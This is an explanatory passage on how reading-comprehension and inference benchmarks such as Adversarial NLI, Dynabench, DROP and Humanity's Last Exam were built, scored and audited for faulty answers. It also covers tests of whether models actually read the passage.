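In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a short passage and a statement, then judges whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The task resembles reading comprehension, with a statement to judge in place of a question. Random guessing scores 33% because the test sets contain equal numbers of each label.

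Each crowd worker received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's probability for each label. Workers had up to five attempts in round 1 and up to ten in later rounds, and earned a bonus if the model was wrong and other people confirmed the label. Two people checked each statement the model misclassified, and if they disagreed, a third decided.

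In one case, the passage describes an Indian politician whose younger brother was a novelist. The worker wrote that he "has a brother who was a novelist and a politician". The right label is "neither", since the passage doesn't show whether the brother was also in politics, but the model labeled the statement definitely correct. One of the two checkers made the same mistake, so a third person was needed to confirm the worker's label.

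Workers tried to fool BERT in round 1. For rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues used several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not rely on weaknesses specific to one copy. They trained these copies on older NLI data and the data from earlier rounds. The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and round 3 added news, fiction, speech and instructions.

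The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the test set from each round as its training data grew.

| RoBERTa's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older data only | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| Plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| All rounds, with the passage hidden | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

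Training RoBERTa on a round's data always raised its score on that round, but workers then found new statements on which it did worse than random guessing. For example, training on round 2 raised its score on that round's test from 19.3% to 44.3%, but it then scored 20.4% on round 3. Because the workers had faced a group of copies of RoBERTa, such low scores suggest they had found weaknesses the copies shared.

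The last row of the table makes the improvement on rounds 2 and 3 less impressive, because it shows that the model improved mostly without using the passages. On those rounds, a model that saw only the statements scored within three points of one that also saw the passages. Nie and colleagues conclude that these later tests were so hard that the best models of the time could do little better than guess from the statement's wording. On round 1, seeing the passages added 24 points.

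The added data did not harm performance on older tests. Replacing some of the older training examples with Adversarial NLI, while keeping the total amount of data constant, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the round 2 development set from 26.1% to 42.9%. Accuracy on SNLI, an older inference benchmark, fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

### The checkers' growing workload

Fooling the model became harder after round 1. The share of examples on which the model was wrong and other people confirmed the label fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2. It rose slightly to 8.6% in round 3, when the passages became more varied, but fell to 6.9% on the Wikipedia passages alone. Workers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in round 1 and 6.4 in later rounds.

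When the model disagreed with a worker's label, the checkers often did not confirm that label. In round 1, the model disagreed on 29.7% of examples, and the checkers confirmed the worker's label in about three-fifths of these. In rounds 2 and 3, they confirmed only about half. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes may be the workers' mistakes, so a benchmark that uses this rule depends increasingly on its checkers.

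Checking also lets some doubtful examples through. In one passage, a man called Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing" in a survey. The worker wrote that Greg gave *some* of this information and labelled the statement "definitely incorrect". Both checkers agreed, because "some" usually suggests "not all". The model judged the statement definitely correct, which is also defensible, since anyone who gives all of something gives some of it.

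Another example has gone out of date. The passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the statement calls *Toolbox Murders* "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The official label is "definitely correct" because the worker wrote the statement in 2019. By 2026 the films were 48 and 22 years old, so a model that used the current year would lose credit despite calculating the ages correctly.

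A language expert labelled 500 examples from each round and considered only 3–4% of them ambiguous or debatable. The expert also found that more than half of the examples in every round required outside facts or reasoning about those facts, rising from 53% in round 1 to 63% in round 3. Even an example with a clear answer may therefore test world knowledge as much as understanding of the passage.

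### Dynabench

Meta AI, then called Facebook AI, turned the method into a public website, Dynabench, in September 2020. In its announcement, the company contrasted the site with fixed benchmarks and promised that "The process cannot saturate". A benchmark saturates when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where anyone could write an example and see the model's answer at once. The site also showed which words had most influenced the model and invited the writer to explain why the model had failed. Other people then checked the example. At the end of a round, researchers could train a stronger model on the new data for writers to try to fool in the next round.

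Dynabench began with four tasks: inference, question answering, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. The first three rounds of inference came from Adversarial NLI, and the first round of question answering used the questions from "Beat the AI". In the second round of question answering, question writers tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and those questions.

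Kiela and colleagues reported that people had found confirmed model errors in 33% to 44% of examples, depending on the task, and took this as proof that the tasks were far from solved. The 33.2% figure for inference can't be an average over all 170,294 inference examples, because about 169,000 of them come from Adversarial NLI, which had a confirmed error rate of 9.5%. It may describe only the newest round.

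The claim that the process cannot saturate holds only if people can keep finding model mistakes at a reasonable cost. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two earlier inference datasets. Kiela and colleagues predicted that costs would rise as models improved and that linguists skilled at probing models for mistakes would become essential. They argued that the higher cost could still be worthwhile if the data remained useful for longer.

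A changing benchmark also makes it hard to compare new models with old ones. Question writers may focus on the weaknesses of the latest model they are trying to fool, and a model trained on their questions may forget what it learned in earlier rounds. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommended testing each model on every round and on good fixed benchmarks. This would solve much of the problem but bring back the fixed tests that Dynabench was supposed to improve on.

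### What became of the platform and the rule

Dynabench became a general tool for evaluating models. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that ran uploaded models and measured their speed, memory use and robustness as well as their accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) added software that let other researchers set up their own tasks. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, then took over the platform from Facebook. When it announced its plans for the site, it counted more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples.

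Several later projects used Dynabench without asking people to write examples that a model gets wrong. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, used it for its leaderboards (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models on the site and rate the replies.

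Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, also used Dynabench to study ordinary conversations. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of medical cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. This supports part of the original argument for Dynabench, that live use can reveal problems that fixed tests miss. However, the participants were looking for help and had no reason to trick the model.

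The MLCommons working group still promotes adversarial data collection. Its page, *Data-centric ML*, lists plans to add three Dynabench tasks a year and to find sustainable funding. The group still considers it an open question whether collecting data this way speeds up progress.

Outside Dynabench, Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of expert-level questions, also accepted only questions that leading models had failed, though its questions generally have no passage to read. For reading comprehension, the loop in "Beat the AI" has become harder to run because current models usually answer in their own words, so someone has to judge whether the answer is wrong before the writer can win. Kiela and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2021 and suggested turning such tasks into multiple choice or asking the writer to judge the answer, although the writer benefits if the model fails.

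## Checking the answers and scoring the responses

The person who writes a question usually writes its reference answer too. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses credit. Such mistakes are more likely when a question needs several steps, so designers ask other people to answer the same questions. They also need a scoring rule that accepts a correct answer in any form.

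### Second opinions on DROP's questions

Dua and colleagues checked DROP's development and test sets in a separate task. At least two more workers saw each question with its passage and either answered it or marked it invalid. They marked 0.7% of the questions invalid, which the researchers then removed. The training questions did not go through this check.

The researchers measured agreement between workers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

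κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people agree on 80 questions out of 100 and would agree on 20 by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.75. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

DROP's kappa was 0.74 overall, with 0.81 for numbers, 0.65 for dates and 0.62 for spans. Chance agreement is probably low because an answer can be any number or phrase. If it were 2%, a kappa of 0.74 would mean that two workers disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. Workers marked fewer than 1% of the questions invalid.

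Some of this disagreement is harmless. One worker may mark "Ada Finch" and another "its owner, Ada Finch", which probably helps explain the low figure for spans. Such differences are less likely with numbers, so even a kappa of 0.81 suggests that workers fairly often miscounted or understood a question differently.

DROP's scoring program accepts any of the collected answers, so a model can still get credit when the question's writer made a mistake or chose unusual wording. But an answer that matches a checker's miscount also gets full credit.

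### Which people set the human score

DROP's human score of 96.4 F1 (94.1 exact match) comes from the researchers themselves, who answered 560 test questions between them. Sampling error could move the exact-match score by about two points either way. The researchers also knew what form an answer should take, because they had designed the task.

SQuAD's designers had instead held out one worker's answer and scored it against the others. Dua and colleagues object that this underestimates people relative to models, partly because the held-out worker has fewer answers to match. If a question has three answers, a model can match any of them, but each worker can match only the other two.

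A third option is to let several workers vote. Suppose three workers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A worker picked at random scores 90%. The majority is right whenever at least two of the three are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The same three people can produce a human score of 90 if their individual scores are averaged, or 97 if their answers are combined by majority vote. Whether a model that scores 94 is better than humans therefore depends on the method. Voting removes only the mistakes that people make separately. If most readers misunderstand an ambiguous question in the same way, the majority answer will also be wrong.

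A careful expert's score is more useful for judging how much models can still improve on a benchmark, because it comes closer to the highest score that the reference answers allow. A randomly chosen worker's score measures what a typical paid reader manages in one attempt. DROP's expert score of 96.4 therefore can't be compared with the falling human scores in "Beat the AI", which came from randomly chosen workers.

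### DROP's version of F1

DROP takes its exact-match score from SQuAD but changes F1 in two ways. An answer gets an F1 of zero if its number differs from the one in the reference, even if the other words match. If an answer has several spans, the scoring program pairs each span with at most one reference span, starting with the pairs that share the most words, and averages the F1 scores. As in SQuAD, if a question has several reference answers, the response gets its highest score against any of them.

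Suppose a model answers "5 years" and the reference is "6 years". Ordinary F1 would be 0.5, because one of the two words matches. DROP gives 0, which is sensible because only the number was in question.

Now suppose the model answers "3 field goals" and the reference is "3". The numbers match, so the usual formula applies. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1:

F1 = 2 × (1/3) × 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

If the reference answer is "3" and a model writes "3 field goals", the model gets only half credit and an exact-match score of 0, even though its answer is correct. It would get full credit if one of the checkers had also written "3 field goals".

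For example, the question of which kickers scored in the game between Denver and Carolina has a reference answer with two spans, "Matt Prater" and "John Kasay". If a model gives "John Kasay" and "Prater", Kasay's name scores 1. "Prater" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so it scores 0.67, and the average is 0.83. But if the model writes "Matt Prater and John Kasay" as one phrase, the program can pair it with only one of the names. That pair scores 0.57 and the other name scores 0, so the average is 0.29, even though any reader would accept the answer.

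This did little harm in 2019, when models copied spans or calculated numbers and learned the expected answer format from DROP's training set. It is much more likely to affect language models that write their answers freely.

### A leaderboard adds DROP and removes it

Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available language models. In late 2023 it added DROP and two other tests to the original four, then removed DROP about three weeks later. The post *Open LLM Leaderboard* on the company's site explains why.

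Most models scored below 10 F1 out of 100 on DROP. Hugging Face had expected models that did well on the four original tests to do well on DROP too, but only a few did.

One fault was in normalisation, the tidying of answers before the program compares them. The program converted each number to a standard form, so a reference answer of "10" became "10.0", but it split answers into words at spaces and not at line breaks. Models often wrote the answer, left a blank line and began a new passage, following the format of the examples in their instructions. The program then treated "10", the line breaks and the word "Passage" as a single word, which it could not convert to a number. The correct answer therefore did not match the reference and scored zero.

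A user had pointed out the same problem in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a discussion thread on the site. Mistral 7B, a small language model, had correctly answered "10" to the first question in the dataset but then started a passage about a New Orleans basketball team, and the program scored the whole output.

The other fault was that the leaderboard ended each answer at the first full stop, so a model that would have written 12.25 was cut off at 12. In a closer look at five models, none had a correct answer with a decimal point. Answers without a full stop ran on into the invented passage until its first sentence ended. For example, if a model wrote "John Kasay" followed by 18 more words, its precision would be 2/20 and its F1 only 0.18.

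Better models tended to lose more points because they followed the format of the examples more closely and so produced more unwanted text. When Hugging Face cut the saved answers at the first line break and scored them again, models with higher scores on other benchmarks also tended to score higher on DROP. Cutting the answers could not restore the missing decimals, however, and a proper correction meant running more than half of the examples again. The whole update had already taken eight years of graphics-processor time, much of it for DROP. The testing software also followed DROP's official scoring code very closely, so somebody would have had to write a new version.

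The faults could also push a model up the ranking. In *Why is this LLM so good at DROP?*, another thread on the site, a user asks how a model with 7 billion parameters had become the best of its size. The main reason was that it scored about 35 points higher on DROP than the previous leader, which added five points to its average over seven tests. In the user's own tests, the model was not the best in any category. One person suggested in reply that its training in breaking questions into parts had helped. But a model could have gained a similar advantage by stopping after it gave its answer.

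Hugging Face later replaced all the leaderboard's tests. DROP was not among the six new ones, which a user lists in the forum post *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* mentions a similar fault in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where cutting off answers at a colon had unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models.

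### Why a model's failures contain so many faulty questions

A label error is a wrong or ambiguous reference answer, and even a perfect scoring program can't correct for it. Adversarial annotation makes these errors a larger share of the benchmark because it keeps the questions a model fails, and a model that answers correctly is counted as failing when the reference is wrong.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers. A model fails 10% of the other 970, or 97 questions. If its answers never match the wrong reference answers, it is also marked wrong on all 30 faulty questions. A designer who keeps only the questions the model failed then has 97 sound questions and 30 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 24% (30/127).

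In general, if e is the original share of faulty questions and f is the model's failure rate on the sound ones, the faulty share of what remains is

e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

A better model makes f smaller, and the faulty share grows:

| Model's failure rate on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 679 | 30 | 4% |
| 10% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
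| 2% | 19 | 30 | 61% |

When designers keep only the questions that a model fails, a weak model such as DROP's BiDAF fails so many sound questions that faulty ones make up only a small share of the set. A strong model fails few sound questions, so most of those kept may be faulty. Similarly, in Adversarial NLI, checkers confirmed a smaller share of the model's apparent errors in the later rounds.

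Checking can undo much of the effect. If checkers in the illustration caught 24 of the 30 faulty questions and wrongly rejected five of the 97 sound ones, only 6% of the remaining questions would be faulty. But checkers must be able to answer the questions, and such people are harder to find when the questions are difficult for specialists.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows what can happen when designers combine a strong model filter with limited checking, although it is not a reading test. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that contributors made about 70,000 attempts to get a question past the filter. About 13,000 questions went on to two rounds of human review, and the finished exam has 2,500.

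In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit used both human experts and AI tools. FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers it examined. It blamed the practice of rewarding questions that models got wrong, and a rule that reviewers need not fully verify an explanation if this would take more than five minutes.

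One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only about five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it behaves like a noble gas, and that it isn't in published lists of Earth's noble gases. A model that answered with the rarest gas on those lists would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question qualify for the benchmark.

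The organisers disputed the size of the problem. In their own review of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule the organisers considered close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts must object before an answer counts as doubtful. Phan and colleagues also argue that such disagreement is normal for expert questions, since doctors often disagree about complex cases.

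Neither figure is strictly an error rate, because an expert can object to a correct answer and several experts can accept a wrong one. It is also unclear how much the model filter contributed to these figures. Specialist questions may attract disagreement however they are chosen, and nobody audited a matching set that the models had answered correctly. Still, if 18% of the answers in this part of the exam were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 82% on it, and a model that scored higher would be reproducing some of the mistakes.

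FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. After the exam's release, the organisers had invited the public to report faults, and in September 2025 they added the 18% figure to their paper. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), came out that January and still had 2,500 questions.

### Cleaning DROP, HotpotQA and SQuAD

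Faulty questions are concentrated among those a model fails, which makes a model filter risky but also makes the faults easier to find. In the illustration, someone who checked only the model's 127 failures would find all 30 faulty questions without reading the other 873.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked fifteen older benchmarks for errors. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand if at least one model's answer differed from the reference. To make a perfect score possible, they corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed.

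Three of the benchmarks test reading comprehension, and the researchers took a random sample of 250 questions from each. One is SQuAD2.0, a 2018 extension of SQuAD that adds questions that cannot be answered from the passage.

| | DROP | HotpotQA | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions removed | 41 (16%) | 66 (26%) | 86 (34%) |
| Reference answers that were wrong | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Questions left | 209 | 184 | 164 |
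| Share of models' apparent errors caused by the benchmark | 77% | 91% | 82% |

Before counting errors on the original questions, Vendrow and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, accept any answer that meant the same as the reference, so the last row doesn't just reflect differences in wording. About three quarters of the mistakes that models seemed to make on DROP came from faults in the questions or their reference answers.

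Some of DROP's reference answers contain simple mistakes. One passage says that a battle ended on 29 September and that three men were executed on 10 October. The reference answer for the number of days between these events is 12, but it should be 11. Another passage describes a trade fair held on 17–22 November. The reference answer for how many days it lasted is 5, which is 22 minus 17, but the fair was open on six days. A model that has learned that DROP questions often call for subtraction would score better on this question than a more careful reader who answered 6.

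HotpotQA mistakenly gives "Buffalo", the animal, as the reference answer to a question about which river a large African bovine bathes in. Some of SQuAD2.0's unanswerable questions are ambiguous or make no sense. A worker wrote one of them, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by replacing "is" with "isn't" in an existing question.

DROP's own checkers marked only 0.7% of questions invalid, whereas Vendrow and colleagues removed 16% of their sample. Because DROP's test set is hidden, the sample came from the development set, which had been through the same validation. But the two groups had different tasks. DROP's checkers had to answer a question if they could, and a person can usually answer an ambiguous question without noticing its other meaning. Vendrow and colleagues were looking for other acceptable answers and had answers from a range of models to draw on.

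Their counts are probably too low in one respect, because they did not inspect questions on which all the models agreed with the reference. The counts may also be too high, because the problems they found in the three reading benchmarks came largely from questions with too many acceptable answers to list, such as what the Edict of Nantes did for French Protestants. Such questions are reasonable to ask about a passage, and the fault lies in scoring them by comparing strings. A cleaned benchmark is therefore more reliable but leans further towards short, factual answers.

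Scoring short answers also takes a lot of work. According to the cleaned dataset's page on Hugging Face, 177 of the 209 remaining DROP questions have a revised list of acceptable answers. Only six of the original answers were wrong, so nearly all the revisions just add equivalents, such as "one" and "1 scoring drive" where the reference was "1".

The errors that remained after cleaning are more informative. On the 209 DROP questions, the models of January 2025 made from 0 mistakes (OpenAI's o1, at its highest effort setting) to 25 (Mistral Small). One question asked which happened second, the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Several models worked out that the blockade came first and then gave it as their answer. Vendrow and colleagues wrote 100 more questions of this kind, and three models failed more than 85% of them, although guessing would get half right. On the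 original DROP, such a consistent weakness would have been hard to distinguish from the false errors. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

### Finding faults from patterns of scores

Researchers at Stanford University have developed a way to choose which questions to inspect. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the fact that most benchmarks report a single average score. This makes sense if the questions all measure one ability. In that case, the probability that a model answers a question correctly should follow a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model:

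P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. If a question has a difficulty of 1, a model with an ability of 2 should get it right 73% of the time, and a model with an ability of 0 should get it right 27% of the time. Models that do well on the other questions should therefore do better on this one. If stronger models fail it while weaker ones pass, the question may be flawed.

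The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the results of many models on every question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. Calculate how strongly success on each question goes with success on each of the others, and average the results.
3. Rank the questions, starting with those that have the lowest or most negative average.
4. Give the top of the list to human experts.

Truong and colleagues tried this on nine benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and Thai, though not DROP. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions from each. In the benchmark with the highest rate, they found faults in 42 of the 50 (84%). They counted ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and failures of the scoring program as faults. In GSM8K they found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision by Vendrow's group had missed. One asks for a total price in dollars, and the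 program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

Such faults can change how models rank. Correcting the questions in GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top. Hugging Face had used similar reasoning on a larger scale when it suspected a problem with DROP because good models were scoring badly on it.

Truong and colleagues also had o1 review questions before the human experts did. It read the first 100 GSM8K questions with their reference answers and some models' responses. About 30 of the questions had faults, nearly all in the scoring, and 98% of the questions o1 flagged were faulty.

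The statistical method needs results from many models. The researchers recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. If every model fails a question, the method can't distinguish a wrong reference answer from a very difficult question, because there is no pattern to compare with the other questions. And if a benchmark tests several skills, a sound question can correlate negatively with the rest. DROP mixes arithmetic on football scores with comparisons of historical dates, so an odd pattern there would justify rereading a question but not deleting it.

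## Testing whether correct answers come from reading

Even if every reference answer is right, a score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Researchers look for evidence of reading by changing the question or the passage and checking whether the model's answers change as a reader's would. The table shows four such checks for the question "How many boats did the Harlow ferry company own at the end of 1905?" The correct answer is four.

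| Check | Example | What a careful reader would do | Surprising result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the question | "the own 1905 boats end How at company of did many the?" | Probably work out the question, with some effort | The score barely falls | The words are enough without their order |
| Shorten the question | "How many boats did the" | Guess | Many answers are still correct | Some answers are easy to guess, and the model may do more than guess when it has the whole question |
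| Replace the passage | A football report | Decline to answer | Many answers are still correct | The model remembers the fact, or the question gives the answer away |
| Make a small edit that changes the answer | "three more" becomes "two more" | Change the answer to three | The model gets the edited version wrong | The edit made the question harder or ambiguous |

The early DROP models could not decline to answer, so answering when given the wrong passage was not a fault, but it is surprising when that answer is correct.

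### Shuffled and shortened questions

In *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021) tested the six publicly available DROP models with shuffled questions, shortened questions and replaced passages. They used 6,848 questions from the development set, 5,850 with numerical answers and 998 comparisons. On the unchanged questions, NAQANet scored 46 F1 and the other five scored between 73 and 80.

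One question asks how many years a population took to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100. It begins "10000 for from years to decrease it population" when all its words are shuffled. The researchers also shuffled the questions in blocks of two or three words, which can keep a phrase like "How many years" together. In the shortening test, the models received only the first two, three or five words of questions that averaged 12 words.

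The table gives approximate F1 scores for three of the models. MTMSN and NeRd build on BERT, and TASE builds on RoBERTa. MTMSN has separate parts for different kinds of answer, while NeRd writes a short program to calculate the answer.

| Question given to the model | MTMSN | NeRd | TASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78 | 79 | 79 |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 73 | 74 | 72 |
| Blocks of two words shuffled | 67 | 71 | 63 |
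| All words shuffled | 50 | 61 | 34 |
| First five words only | 23 | 25 | 24 |
| First three words only | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| First two words only | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Al-Negheimish and colleagues report that the top models still scored between 35% and 61% F1 when every word in the question was moved from its original position. NAQANet's score barely changed. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were not reasoning about the questions.

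One objection is that a shuffled question may still be understandable. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) points out that people can often make sense of scrambled text. The shuffled population question still contains both populations and the words "decrease" and "years". Word order also hardly matters to the answer, because the reader finds the two years and subtracts one from the other whether the population fell from 10,000 to 1,100 or rose from 1,100 to 10,000.

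NeRd scored 25 when given only the first five words of each question and 61 when given all the words shuffled. If it had only been recognising the type of question and then guessing, the two scores should have been close, so most of the 61 must have come from the words after the first five. The gap was similar for MTMSN but only about ten points for TASE.

NeRd's scores on passages with few and many numbers support the same conclusion. Given five words, it scored 33 when the passage contained at most 12 numbers and 19 when it contained more than 23. Guessing would produce this pattern, because a passage with fewer numbers allows fewer calculations. Given the whole question shuffled, NeRd scored 60 and 58. The objection is therefore largely right about NeRd. Its shuffled score shows that many DROP questions can be answered with their words out of order, which is a weakness of the benchmark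 as much as of the model.

Models still score too high on the shortened questions, given that these have lost most of their content. One likely cause is that some answers recur often, with the five most common covering almost 20% of the data. Given only two words of each question, NeRd gave the exact answer to 17.8% of the questions whose answer was among the ten most common, and to 4.2% of the rest. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suspect that the passages also contribute, because most describe a football game, a census or a historical event in much the same way each time. A model could learn where the useful numbers usually appear in a football report and pick one without knowing which one answers the question.

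### The right answer with the wrong passage

For the replacement test, the researchers paired each question with a random passage from the development questions, one fixed passage from the hidden test set, or the words "This is a sentence." The models still scored between 10 and 17 F1. Most of their correct answers were to comparison questions, some of which can be answered without a passage. For example, one asks whether households or people are the larger group, and a town almost always has more people than households.

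The table shows how many comparison questions each model answered correctly with the right passage, and what share of those it still answered correctly with a random passage.

| Model | Correct with the right passage | Still correct with a random passage |
|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 635 | 98% |
| NeRd | 758 | 72% |
| TASE | 829 | 63% |
| GenBERT | 704 | 57% |
| MTMSN | 728 | 56% |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 22% |

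A model that picked at random between two named options would keep about half of its correct answers. GenBERT and MTMSN kept not much more than that. NAQANet, which can copy its answer from the question, kept nearly all of its correct answers, so the passage had almost no influence on which option it chose.

The 98% is the share of NAQANet's correct answers that stayed correct with a random passage, not its accuracy. A model that always chose the option named first would keep 100% of its correct answers but get only about half of all the comparisons right. NAQANet answered 64% of the 998 comparisons correctly with the right passage and at least 62% with a random one. This is better than guessing, so the wording of the questions provides some clues to the answers, but far fewer than the 98% suggests. Because NAQANet did almost as well with a random passage, its good results on either-or comparisons,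 which Wallace and colleagues had found surprising, are weaker evidence that it could compare numbers.

NumNet+ kept only 22%, well below what choosing between the options would give, so it must often have answered with something else when given the wrong passage. Al-Negheimish and colleagues think this is because NumNet+ has a component that relates the passage's numbers to each other, so its answers change when the numbers do. This change in answers shows that the model used the passage, but not that it used it correctly.

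These tests are more direct than DROP's question-only baseline, a model trained without the passages. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that a model trained on the full input may not use the shortcuts that a model trained on part of it has to use. They took inference examples that a model could label correctly without the context, then edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on complete examples were still able to give the new label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that some models do rely on the shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

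### Training models to reject shuffled text

Normal training does little to make a model use word order if it can get the answers without it. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) tried to change this in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*. They added one shuffled example to the training data for every normal one, labelled the shuffled examples "invalid", and gave NAQANet and two sizes of MTMSN an extra output for this label.

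The retrained models rejected at least 95% of the shuffled questions and at least 99% of the shuffled passages. NAQANet wrongly rejected 3.2% of normal questions, and the MTMSN models rejected at most 0.2%. Their scores on normal questions stayed about the same.

A model can therefore easily pass the shuffling test without showing that its correct answers come from reading. It can learn to detect scrambled text as a separate task and answer normal questions as before. The researchers did find some benefit beyond detection in natural language inference. For example, "The captain near the owner shouted" does not imply "The owner shouted", although it ends with the same three words. On misleading examples of this general kind, training with shuffled text raised BERT's accuracy from 0.6% to 38%.

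### Contrast sets

A shuffled question no longer makes sense, so it's hard to say what the right response is. A contrast set avoids this by changing a test question slightly so that it still makes sense but has a different answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made such sets for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They argue that the people who built a dataset should do the editing, because they know which abilities it is meant to test. Several of DROP's designers took part. The editors worked without feedback from a model, so that the edits would not simply target one model's weaknesses.

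For DROP, three people spent about 16 hours writing and checking 947 edited questions in 623 sets, using three kinds of edit. The scores below are for MTMSN on a sample of 100.

| Edit | Example | Share of sample | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a reasoning step | Ask for the difference between two quantities instead of one of them | 38% | 67.5 |
| Reverse part of the meaning | "Shortest" becomes "longest", or "How many countries" becomes "Which countries" | 37% | 53.2 |
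| Change the order of events | Swap the dates of two events in the passage | 25% | 47.3 |

One DROP passage describes how Spain regained Bahia, in Brazil, in the spring of 1625 and repulsed the English at Cádiz in the autumn. Suppose the question is which of these happened first. The answer is regaining Bahia, but a model can get this right by choosing whichever event the passage mentions first, because DROP's passages usually relate events in order.

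An editor could change "In the autumn" to "In the autumn of the previous year". The correct answer would then be the fighting at Cádiz, but a model that picks the event mentioned first in the passage would still answer Bahia. The editor could also leave the passage alone and swap the two events in the question. The correct answer would still be Bahia, so this change would catch a model that always chooses the option named first in the question.

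The MTMSN model scored 79.9 F1 on DROP's original test and 54.2 on the edited questions, the largest fall among the ten datasets. It did worst on questions edited to change the order of events, which does not make them more complicated, and best on questions edited to add a reasoning step. Harder reasoning therefore probably does not fully explain the fall, although the sample is small.

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which the model answers every question correctly, including the original. For DROP, an answer counts as correct if its F1 is above 0.8. In the Bahia example, a model that always chose the event mentioned first would get two of the three versions right, so its average would be 67% but its consistency would be 0.

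MTMSN's consistency was 39.0%. This is lower than its ordinary score partly because a model is less likely to get every answer right in a larger set, just as it is less likely to get every step right in a longer MuSiQue question. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between sets of similar size.

It is also unclear how well people would do on the edited DROP questions, because Gardner and colleagues didn't test themselves on them. They did test themselves on four of the other datasets, where their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. They add that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has the ability being tested, since no editor can try every possible change.

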